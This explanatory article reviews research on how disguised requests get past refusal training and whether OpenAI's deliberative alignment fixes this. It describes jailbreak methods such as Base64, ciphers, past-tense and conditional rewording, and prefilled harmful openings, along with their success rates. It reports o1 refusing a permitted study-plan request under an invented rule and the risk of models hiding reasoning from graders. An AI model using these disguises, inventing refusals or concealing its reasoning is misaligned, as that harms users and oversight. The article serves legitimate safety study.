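# Does reasoning about safety policy help AI models refuse disguised harmful requests?

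## Disguised requests and why ordinary refusal training misses them

Companies train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, malware or weapons. A disguised request asks for the same harmful thing in a different form. Someone may reword it, translate it, encode it, put it inside a story or add a polite justification. Models that refuse the plain version often answer the disguised one. Since late 2024, developers have tried to close this gap by teaching models to recall a written safety policy and reason about it before they answer. OpenAI calls its version of this method deliberative alignment and reports that refusals learned this way carry over to forms of request that the training did not include.

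In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The developer then trains it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates responses, and training shifts it toward those that score well. Refusal training applies such methods to harmful requests paired with direct refusals, with no reasoning in between. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate thinking, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer.

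### Two ways to be wrong

Two error rates measure how well a model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) stress in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that lowering one tends to raise the other. In a hypothetical test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a model that refused all 200 would have an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

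| Invented model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses selectively | 12 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 12% | 9% |

The model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful half of the test, but nobody would want to use it. The share of harmful requests in real traffic also matters. If only 10 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the selective model would answer about one of those 10 and refuse roughly 900 harmless ones. A lower attack success rate therefore means little unless the over-refusal rate is reported with it.

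### The problem stated formally

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its correct label, that is, the kind of response the developer's policy calls for. A disguise is a transformation $t$ that turns $x$ into a different prompt $t(x)$ and leaves $y$ as it was. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from OpenAI, use this notation to contrast two kinds of training. Standard training looks for a model $f$ with a low average loss $\ell$ (a number that measures how wrong a response is) over $n$ training examples, each a prompt $x_i$ with its label $y_i$:

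$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training looks for a model that does well even under the worst transformation in some set $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \ell\big(f(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The second formula would solve the problem if anyone could write down $\mathcal{T}$. A person with the safety policy can usually tell whether a particular rewording changes the correct response, but no one can list all such rewordings in advance. Developers therefore play what Zaremba and colleagues call "whack-a-mole", in which they train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones. Developers need $f(t(x))$ to match $y$ when $t$ is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples the model trained on. This must hold for harmless prompts too, because a model that refused all encoded text would withstand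 every encoded attack but would also refuse a student who had encoded a recipe.

$y$ need not be a choice between refusing and answering. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) replaces all-or-nothing refusal with a reward that penalizes unsafe output according to its severity and gives credit for partial or indirect help. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with its earlier model o3, and reported that GPT-5's answers were much more helpful overall and safer on prompts with both good and bad uses. Rewording a request can also change $y$ without anyone noticing, so some disguises that seem to succeed have actually made the request milder. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether reworded harmful requests kept their original intent. It judged that 92% to 94% of paraphrases,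 translations and mixed-language versions did, but only 82% of versions recast as indirect or hypothetical questions.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and most later work still starts from them.

The first is competing objectives. A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay within safety rules. These aims agree on most prompts, but an attacker can word a prompt so that they conflict, for example by setting rules for the answer's form that a refusal would break. Training rewarded the model for following harmless-looking instructions, and once an answer has started in a cooperative tone, a sudden reversal would be unlikely given the text the model was pretrained on. Wei and colleagues tried two such attacks on GPT-4 with 32 harmful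 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests under one attack and 25% under the other, compared with 3% when the requests were undisguised. When the researchers changed the rules so that a refusal would no longer break them, the rates dropped to 6% and 0%, which shows that the attacks depended on those particular rules and not just on the presence of extra instructions.

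The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. The clearest case in the paper is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the main Base64 test, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its outputs were unclear. It appeared safer because it could not follow the encoded text. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, but its refusals had not carried over to it.

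Most of the 30 methods in the study worked on only a minority of requests when used alone. Combinations did much better, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one method succeeded against GPT-4 and at least one against Claude v1.3. The researchers then tested 317 more requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three best methods succeeded on 96% of these for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The standard for success was loose, since any on-topic response counted, whatever its quality. The researchers also had no access to the companies' training data, so they based their account of the causes on the models' outward behavior.

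In the study, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play request, including a harmless control request, probably because Anthropic's whack-a-mole training against role play had taught it to reject the format. It remained vulnerable to the other methods.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what training optimizes and safety training may not cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Models have become vastly more capable since 2023, and a recent benchmark offers some evidence on whether safety has kept up. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages and found average attack success rates of 34.5% in English, 43.9% in German and 48.3% in Spanish, although the models scored almost as well on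 a general knowledge test in Spanish (87.7%) as in English (89.2%). Across the hundred pairs of model and language, knowledge scores and attack success correlated at −0.47. After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation fell to −0.03, leaving almost no link between fluency and safety. However, the benchmark builds its prompts around particular countries, so the gaps between languages may partly reflect differences in subject matter.

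Safety training partly transfers between languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), training on safety examples in several languages improved refusals in other languages nearly as much as in the training languages. The training also often increased refusals of closely matched harmless prompts, and larger models showed the same trade-off. The degree of mismatched generalization therefore depends on how a new prompt differs from the training examples.

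### A change of tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, July 2024) showed that refusals can fail on requests in ordinary English as well as on unusual inputs such as encoded messages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each into a question about how people did such a thing in the past, and tried 20 differently worded versions of each on every target model. They counted an attack as a success if GPT-4 judged that any of the 20 versions had produced a harmful answer.

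GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with 1% of the plain requests and 88% of the past-tense ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 53%, and Llama-3 8B's from 0% to 27%. Allowing twenty attempts per request inflates these figures, but a single attempt succeeded on GPT-4o for 57% of the requests. When Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, graded the same GPT-4o experiment, the success rate was 65% instead of 88%. The attack worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where the researchers suggest that telltale words may be enough to trigger a refusal. Future-tense questions were less effective than past-tense ones, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude.

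An older attack appends machine-optimized strings of characters to a request. In the same setting, such strings worked on 47% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for GPT-4o, according to the Llama judge. OpenAI had evidently fixed this known weakness in the newer model, but a plain grammatical change, which nobody seems to have trained against, still got past its refusals.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then added the new disguise to the training data, as a developer would. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations in varying proportions. They tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

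| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Attack success rate, past tense | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This vulnerability is easy to fix, but the fix increases over-refusal, as the last column shows. At 30%, the model has moved most of the way toward the one in the invented example that refuses everything. The 2% mixture cuts attacks by two thirds and adds three points of over-refusal, and more careful data would probably do better still. However, the fix requires someone to have already found the disguise.

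Past-tense rewording also worked on the first reasoning models. With 20 attempts, the attack success rate reached 84% on OpenAI's o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview. In successful cases, the reasoning summary often described the request as possibly harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical. Many of these answers were less specific than those of older models, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubt that all of them should count as failures. The condition that $t$ leaves $y$ unchanged is hard to apply here, because a sensible policy may allow a general account of how a crime was once committed, but a usable recipe is still harmful when written in the past tense.

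Changing the tense of a request is one of several grammatical changes that can get past refusal training. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same benchmark in seven grammatical forms other than the command and gave 16 open models ten tries at each request. The conditional raised the attack success rate most in every model, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activations, could still tell harmful from harmless requests with about 70% accuracy whatever the grammar, so the models still represented the harm internally. In Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, the researchers found an internal feature that responds to imperative verbs and amplified it. The model then refused every harmful non-command request it had previously answered, compared with 18% when they amplified random features. It also began refusing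 roughly half to two thirds of the harmless requests. Refusal in this model seems to require both harmful content and the form of a command.

The training data may explain this. In three public post-training datasets, between 59% and 87% of user requests are commands, depending on the dataset and the training stage. Klerings and colleagues tested the link by training a Llama-3.1 8B base model three times. With no safety examples, attacks phrased as conditional requests succeeded 90% of the time. Safety examples phrased as commands reduced that rate only to 85%, though they reduced the rate for attacks phrased as commands to zero. Safety examples in mixed grammatical forms reduced the conditional rate to 8%, but the rate for commands rose from zero to 23%, likely because fewer of the safety examples were commands while the rest of the data still taught the model to obey them. The evidence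 for mixing grammatical forms comes from one small training run.

Rewording a harmful request can get past a model's refusal, but no single wording does so reliably. Zhou and colleagues sent 370 harmful requests in five wordings to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no wording that was consistently more dangerous. Of 20 comparisons with the original phrasing, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in most of those the rewording was safer. The failures depended on the particular combination of request and wording. For 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, the model responded safely to the original wording but harmfully to at least one rewording. In a separate set of harmless prompts, the models answered 6% to 18% in the original wording but refused at least one rewording. Chance variation does not explain the harmful cases, because no new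 harmful answer appeared when the researchers repeated the original wording five times on two of the models.

These numbers are far below those for the past tense, even on GPT-4o, which both studies tested. Zhou and colleagues did not include a past-tense form, drew one response per wording with randomness turned off, and counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave operationally useful help, all of which lowers their figures. The two sets of results are consistent if refusal training covers most rewordings but misses a few that would have been hard to predict.

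### Safety in the first few tokens

While the studies of grammar concern what a model reads, Qi, Panda and colleagues examined what it writes in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (June 2024). They compared safety-trained models with their base models at each token of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, which meant safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

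How this can pass for safety is clear from a small calculation. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. The probability that the model produces the whole answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero, and the model looks safe in every ordinary test. But the second factor can still be 1, in which case the model will complete the harmful response if anything gets it past the first token.

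Two experiments support this picture. Llama-2-7B-Chat started its response with one of two stock refusal phrases for 96% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues forced the base model, which had no safety training, to start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to as low as 2%, so a few opening words provided most of the benefit of safety training. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the safety-trained model the first tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. It produced harmful content in 42% of cases when given five tokens and in 57% when given 40.

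Ordinary refusal training doesn't teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses do not write refusals that begin halfway through one. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what would follow. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer then fell from 42% to 3%, and that of an attack using optimized character strings fell from 37% to 18% on the same benchmark. The training barely reduced the model's general usefulness.

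That work used seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, but later research has reinforced its account of the cause. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, roughly, that if a base model continues a long enough opening in the same vein, standard fine-tuning sends only a weak signal to later positions at every update. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which a model sees its training examples, which suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did between positions 20 and 100. Shallowness results from how developers usually train models, and other training methods reduce it.

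*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tests whether refusal involves reasoning at all. The paper describes switching off the neurons that mattered most for reasoning tasks in two small chat models. The models became worse at reasoning but still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally, and the paper concludes that current safety training is largely superficial. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a shortcut works on plainly worded harmful requests because they are easy to recognize without reasoning. It leaves open whether reasoning would help with requests that are hard to recognize.

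Shallow training makes it easier for disguised requests to succeed. If a model's safety depends mostly on its choice of opening words, a disguise only has to make an ordinary opening more likely than a refusal. A request can do this by taking a form that refusal training never covered, or by demanding that the answer take a certain form. Once the model has begun an ordinary answer, it is unlikely to switch to a refusal.

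### Four conditions for a safe response

Better openings alone would not be enough, because a model can also go wrong before it writes anything. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to separate its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data and a developer's instructions from a user's. There must be a safety policy that says what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts. The model must know that policy, and it must be able to apply it to particular cases, including cases unlike its training data, since those are the ones an attacker will choose.

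The following table uses the list to show where each disguise causes a model to fail. Zaremba and colleagues do not make these assignments, which are inferences from the experiments on each type of failure.

| Kind of disguise | Condition under most strain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a web page or document | Separating the input | Text from a stranger looks like an order from the user |
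| Demands about the form of the answer | Separating the input; a policy for conflicts | A legitimate kind of instruction collides with a safety rule |
| Polite or professional justification | A policy that covers the case; knowing it | Whether a stated purpose changes the right response depends on the detail of the rule |
| Story or role play | Applying the policy | The harmful content is the same inside an unfamiliar frame |
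| Code or less common language | Applying the policy | The model can read the text but has rarely or never seen a refusal follow it |
| Change of tense or grammatical mood | Applying the policy; for history, a policy that covers the case | Refusals are tied partly to commands, and some historical questions deserve an answer |

Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to the law and the model to a judge. Their experiments test whether more thinking time makes a better judge, which addresses only the fourth condition, and they mostly use unambiguous rules. The comparison helps to sort failures by how they can be fixed. When o1-preview revealed too much in answer to a historical question, it may have misapplied a clear rule, which more careful reasoning could correct, or the policy may have been unclear about history, in which case someone needs to write a better rule.

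Ordinary refusal training helps least with the third condition. The training data contains requests and refusals but not the rule that connects them, so the model has to infer the rule. When most of the requests are phrased as commands, "refuse what is harmful" and "refuse harmful commands" fit the data about equally well.

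## How deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about policy

Deliberative alignment adds the missing safety rules to the training data. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They trace many failures of earlier safety training to models having to respond immediately, without extra thought for hard cases, and having to infer safety standards from large sets of labeled examples instead of learning them directly. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series of reasoning models, including o1 and o3. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had the same kind of training.

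### From written policy to trained model

Training starts from a reasoning model that OpenAI has taught to be helpful without using any safety-relevant data. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, notes in its explainer *Deliberative alignment* that such a model will comply with any request, however dangerous. The model can already think through a problem at length, but it hasn't been trained to refuse, so what it writes about safety in the next step comes largely from the policy it is given.

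The researchers then take prompts sorted by safety category, such as extremism or violence. For each prompt, they put the policy text for its category into the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. The model uses these rules to reason about the request, then writes an answer. Each resulting example contains the prompt, a reasoning trace that cites the rules, and the answer.

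No person writes or labels these answers. Guan and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because fewer people are qualified to label a model's output as the model gets more capable. People still have to write the policy, and Guan and colleagues use human experts to evaluate the finished model.

Some of the generated traces will misread the policy, so a second model that also has the policy text grades them. The researchers keep only the examples that it scores well. This is meant to ensure that the model being trained learns from good readings of the policy.

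Next, the researchers delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the starting model on what remains. Training a model to do without a text what it previously did with that text is known as context distillation. Let $x$ be the prompt, $s$ the policy text, $z$ the trace and $a$ the answer. The starting model produced $z$ and $a$ from $s$ and $x$ together. Fine-tuning adjusts a model $p_\theta$ to make the same trace and answer likely from $x$ alone, by minimizing this sum over the filtered examples:

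$$-\sum \Big[\log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \log p_\theta(a \mid x, z)\Big]$$

The policy $s$ is no longer an input, but the traces still refer to it. The first term trains the model to predict these traces, which requires learning what the rules are and when each one applies. The second term trains it to give an answer that fits the reasoning. In ordinary refusal training, the sum would contain only $\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$, where $a$ is a refusal, with no reference to the rules. Qi and colleagues found that such training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Deliberative alignment also trains the model on the whole trace before the answer.

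Deleting the policy makes the model's task harder. While generating the data, the researchers give the model the rules for the right category. After training, the model sees only the user's message and has to work out which rules are relevant. A disguise can interfere with this, since the wording of a request may suggest the wrong category or none at all.

The last step is reinforcement learning, on which OpenAI spends a large amount of computation. The model answers prompts without the policy, and a grader that has the policy scores the answers:

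$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,a)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x, a; s)\big]$$

The grader computes its score $R$ from the prompt, the answer and the policy, without seeing the trace. BlueDot explains that the trace is hidden because a model penalized for "bad thoughts" might learn to keep them out of its trace and still act on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to pupils whose history teacher graded their reflections on how they had done their homework. They wrote about seeking out primary sources but used Wikipedia. OpenAI therefore selects traces for quality only in the fine-tuning stage.

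A grader that sees only the answer cannot tell whether a refusal came from a sound reading of the policy or was an accident. The grader is also a model, and BlueDot warns that a mistake in the initial setup could grow through the later stages with no person to catch it. A grader that misread a disguised request might reward a harmful answer to it. Unlike the model it grades, though, the grader can read the finished answer, where the harm may be much plainer than in the request.

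Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what that part contributes. They found that supervising the model's reasoning during fine-tuning gives it "a strong prior", meaning a tendency to consult the policy, and that reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning about safety.

### Where other methods use the policy

Written rules played a part in safety training before deliberative alignment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, often following written guidelines. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces many of the human raters with a model that judges responses against a list of principles. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the announcement of OpenAI's method, argues that both approaches use the rules only to produce training labels. The model being trained never sees the rules and has to infer them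 from the labels.

| Method | Who or what applies the rules during training | What the model learns from | What happens when a user asks something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Human raters | Ratings of answers | The model answers directly |
| Constitutional AI | A model with written principles | Labels or ratings from that model | The model answers directly |
| Deliberative alignment | A model with the safety policy | Traces that cite the policy, then ratings of answers | The model recalls relevant rules, reasons, then answers |

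OpenAI also distinguishes its method from Self-Refine, in which a model drafts, criticizes and revises its answer. Self-Refine follows a fixed routine, and the model has not been taught a policy to check its draft against.

Astral Codex Ten describes deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought. The description is fair with regard to AI judgment, since both methods use a model's interpretation of written rules to train its successor. The blog argues that this isn't circular, because a model that can pass college-level math tests can also understand a list of rules, and the hard part is getting it to act on them.

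However, OpenAI's comparison changes two things at once, because models trained with deliberative alignment have seen the policy and also think before answering. Comparing o1 with an older chatbot therefore cannot separate the effect of the policy from that of the thinking. The two don't have to go together, since a developer could use Constitutional AI on a model that reasons, or train a model to think about safety without any particular policy text.

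### An encoded request, step by step

OpenAI's announcement includes a shortened trace of o1 handling a disguised request. The user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. The question is in a simple cipher that swaps each letter for another, and the user tells the model to respond in plain text and not to print the decoded message.

At first o1 follows these instructions. In its trace, it plans to decode the message silently, then works letter by letter and writes the question out in ordinary English. Decoding removes the disguise, leaving a plainly worded harmful request, the kind that safety training covers best.

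The model then describes what the user wants, calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed" and turns to the policy. It reasons that running a pornographic site may be legal, but wanting to hide from the police suggests a crime, a distinction that a filter for suspicious words would probably miss. It concludes that the user is asking for help with wrongdoing, which the policy forbids. A model that considered only the subject might have refused because the question concerned pornography, or answered because the business was legal.

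Next, o1 returns to the instruction to complete the request in plain text. This is a case of competing objectives, which an ordinary chatbot has to settle as it chooses its opening words. In the trace, o1 writes out both sides and concludes that following the instruction would mean giving forbidden help. It also writes that the user presumably encoded the text to get around the policy. It then refuses in one sentence, as OpenAI's guidelines on refusal style require.

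In the published excerpt, the model classified the request as disallowed before it mentioned the trick, so it could have refused without flagging possible coded text. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the reasoning rather slow and square but agreed that it gets "the right answer, for the right reason". However, OpenAI picked the example, and we can't tell from one trace how often o1 reasons this way or whether the written reasoning caused the refusal.

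A model that recalls rules from memory can also make up rules. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report released with the o1 model, describes a case in which a user asked for a study plan, apparently for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that application essays are a kind of evaluation and that using AI for them might be cheating. It called this "doping" and refused, although OpenAI had no rule against this use.

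OpenAI found the case while looking for deception. It used GPT-4o to review the reasoning and answers that o1-preview, an early version of o1, gave to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. GPT-4o flagged 180 responses, and 91 of these involved an invented policy that led the model to withhold something. That is fewer than one in a thousand responses, but the search wasn't designed to find mistakes about policy, so it may have missed many invented rules. Such errors are a likely result of removing the policy from the prompt, where the model could have checked it.

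Recalling the policy correctly may not be enough. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that safety principles written only as detailed, code-like rules can make a model too strict or brittle. If the policy itself allows or forbids the wrong requests, careful reasoning will lead the model to the wrong answer.

### How o1 scored

OpenAI's main comparison tested the o1 models against GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024. It used one benchmark to test whether models comply with harmful requests and another to test whether they refuse harmless ones.

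StrongREJECT tests resistance to common jailbreaks, that is, published techniques for getting past a model's refusals. OpenAI reports a demanding version of the score called goodness@0.1, which counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. If $g_{ij}$ is the safety of the response to request $i$ under technique $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $W_i$ is the tenth of the techniques that work best on that request, then

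$$\text{goodness@}0.1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{j \in W_i} g_{ij}$$

Suppose there are 30 techniques, and a model resists 27 of them on every request but fails completely against the other three. Its average safety is 90%, but its goodness@0.1 is zero. The measure falls between the average and the worst case, which adversarial training targets. It suits the problem because an attacker can try several disguises and needs only one to work.

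XSTest measures over-refusal. Its harmless prompts look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. They are, in a sense, the reverse of disguised harmful requests, so a model that judges what a prompt asks for rather than how it is worded should do well on both benchmarks.

When OpenAI plotted the two scores together, the o1 models moved past the best combination of safety and permissiveness that the other models had reached. The system card also reports that they did much better than GPT-4o on jailbreaks, with the largest gain on StrongREJECT. It gives exact figures for several other tests, converted here into error rates:

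| Test | Kind of error | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard refusal test | Unsafe answers | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenAI's harder refusal test | Unsafe answers | 28.7% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 8% |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats | Unsafe answers | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 2% |
| OpenAI's standard refusal test | Harmless requests refused | 9% | 7% | 10% | 7% |
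| XSTest | Harmless requests refused | 7.6% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 6% |

o1 improved most clearly on the harder refusal test, where it gave unsafe answers less than a third as often as GPT-4o. Over-refusal changed much less, and o1 wrongly refused more XSTest prompts than o1-preview did. Still, o1 was safer than GPT-4o on these text tests without refusing more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's simple fix for past-tense requests had not achieved both.

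On prompts that combined text with images, o1 refused only 4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, but its share of unsafe answers was higher, at 4% compared with 1%. Most users would probably still prefer o1's balance.

These scores come from models that are now two years old, and they are weak evidence about deliberative alignment in particular. OpenAI gave o1 far more training in reasoning of every kind than GPT-4o. According to the system card, o1 also has OpenAI's earlier safety measures, including training to refuse harmful requests. The gap between the models' scores reflects all these differences. To find out what deliberative alignment contributes, researchers have to change only the safety training.

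### Leaving encoded and non-English prompts out

To test whether the training carries over to unfamiliar requests, Guan and colleagues left encoded or non-English prompts out of the safety data and then tested the resulting models on prompts of those kinds. They report "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios". Of OpenAI's published results, this one is the most relevant to disguised requests, because it rules out the simplest explanation for o1's success, which is that o1 had already been trained to refuse such prompts.

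How much the result explains depends on which models one compares. For encoded requests, there are three useful comparisons:

| Models compared | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| No safety training, and safety training on plain text only | Whether safety training carries over to encoded requests at all |
| Safety training on plain text only, and on both plain and encoded text | How much the encoded examples add |
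| Reasoning about policy, and direct refusals, both trained on the same plain text | Whether the reasoning is responsible for the carry-over |

Leaving out part of the data helps with the comparisons in the top two rows, but determining whether reasoning is responsible requires a matching model trained on direct refusals. This need is especially clear for languages, because *How I Aligned Your Model* found that safety training partly carries over from one language to another anyway. Researchers outside OpenAI have tried similar training on open models, as in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025), and *STAIR* (2025) reports scores for open reasoning models after deliberative alignment.

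The test also doesn't show what the model knew before safety training. A model can decode a message only if it has learned the code somewhere, most likely in pretraining, so even if an encoding is absent from the safety data, it is not entirely new to the model. Pretraining may also have included articles about people who hide harmful requests in code. If so, the model could recognize the trick without learning it from the safety data.

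The result matters even if the model already knew the code. GPT-4 was easier to attack because it could read Base64, so a method that used the same ability for defense would be an improvement. The trace of the encoded request suggests how this could work. Once o1 has decoded the message into plain English, the request is no longer out-of-distribution, and the model can treat it like the examples it trained on.

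But the same mechanism suggests a limit. Once a model decodes a cipher or translates a foreign language, it can see what the user is requesting. When a story or a false professional excuse disguises the request, the model can read every word but must still judge what the user would gain from an answer. Success with encoded and non-English prompts is therefore only weak evidence of how well a model handles disguises that change a request's apparent purpose.

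A full test would also measure over-refusal on harmless encoded messages and on harmless questions in languages missing from the safety data. Otherwise, a model could pass the encoded half of the test by refusing every encoded message, and XSTest would not reveal this because its prompts are in ordinary English.

### Jailbreaks built for older models

Mowshowitz objected to the benchmark results for a different reason: the jailbreaks tested had been designed against models that did not use deliberative alignment. He therefore expected new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought. In his experience, a model could detect most existing jailbreaks by checking whether the prompt looked like one, which helps explain why o1 did so well against them. It also gives attackers a reason to look for prompts that still seem acceptable after the model reasons about them.

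This objection still applies to the goodness@0.1 score, which is based on the most effective techniques for each request, but only those from a fixed list. If every technique on the list relies on the model answering without thinking, a reasoning model can score well and still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was "fully aware of this issue", and the company's description of its tests is fairly careful. The system card says that the tests measure robustness to "known jailbreaks". They used StrongREJECT as well as jailbreaks from real ChatGPT traffic, publicly known techniques and people OpenAI had asked to attack its models. The announcement claims better "robustness to jailbreaks" without specifying known ones. Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later conceded the general point when they wrote of "whack-a-mole".

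An attack could work on reasoning models without being designed for them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion developed their method of rewording requests in the past tense on ordinary chatbots, but it also got past o1-mini and o1-preview on most requests.

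## Refusal training and reasoning training compared on unfamiliar disguises

To separate the effect of reasoning about safety from o1's other advantages, researchers can train two copies of one model on the same harmful requests. One copy imitates direct refusals, and the other imitates written reasoning that ends in a refusal. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's open Llama 3.1 models in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*.

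The researchers started from base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and no safety training. The larger of their two training sets contained 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary requests, and the smaller one contained 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests. GPT-4o wrote the responses for both copies.

To produce the reasoning, the researchers put guidelines before each harmful request. The guidelines mostly concern how to think and do not list forbidden subjects. The model is supposed to work in steps, consider several approaches, criticize its own reasoning, score its safety from 0 to 1, and consult the lowest score before answering. The researchers then used one model to check that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, to check that the answer was a refusal. As in deliberative alignment, they deleted the guidelines and fine-tuned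 on the examples that passed, but they used general advice instead of a detailed policy and did no reinforcement learning.

The test prompts included plain harmful requests and several disguises absent from the training data: popular role-play prompts collected online, prompts that falsely claim the conversation is encoded in a cipher, past-tense questions and persuasive framings. Llama Guard judged each response alongside the original, undisguised request.

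### Safe answers that one response misses

Evaluators usually test a model on a single response, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. Wang, Qin and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers the same prompt N times with some randomness and only the safest answer counts. The 8B model trained on direct refusals complied with 58% of the cipher prompts in the single-response test, 34% with eight samples and 16.5% with 64. On persuasion prompts, its compliance rate fell from 92% to 64% and then to 32% with the same sample counts.

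The researchers conclude that refusal-trained models already hold the knowledge they need, mostly from pretraining, and that refusal training fails to bring it out reliably. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because large values of N make a safe answer easy to find. If each sample is safe with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that all N are harmful is

$$(1-q)^N$$

A model that complied 95% of the time would have $q = 0.05$. With 64 samples, its measured attack success rate would be $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%. Random sampling also produces some rambling or irrelevant answers, which a classifier may label safe. Best-of-N sampling therefore shows that the model can produce safe answers, but not that it understands why the request is harmful. Best-of-N scoring is the reverse of the scoring in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense test, where the attacker had 20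 attempts and needed only one harmful answer.

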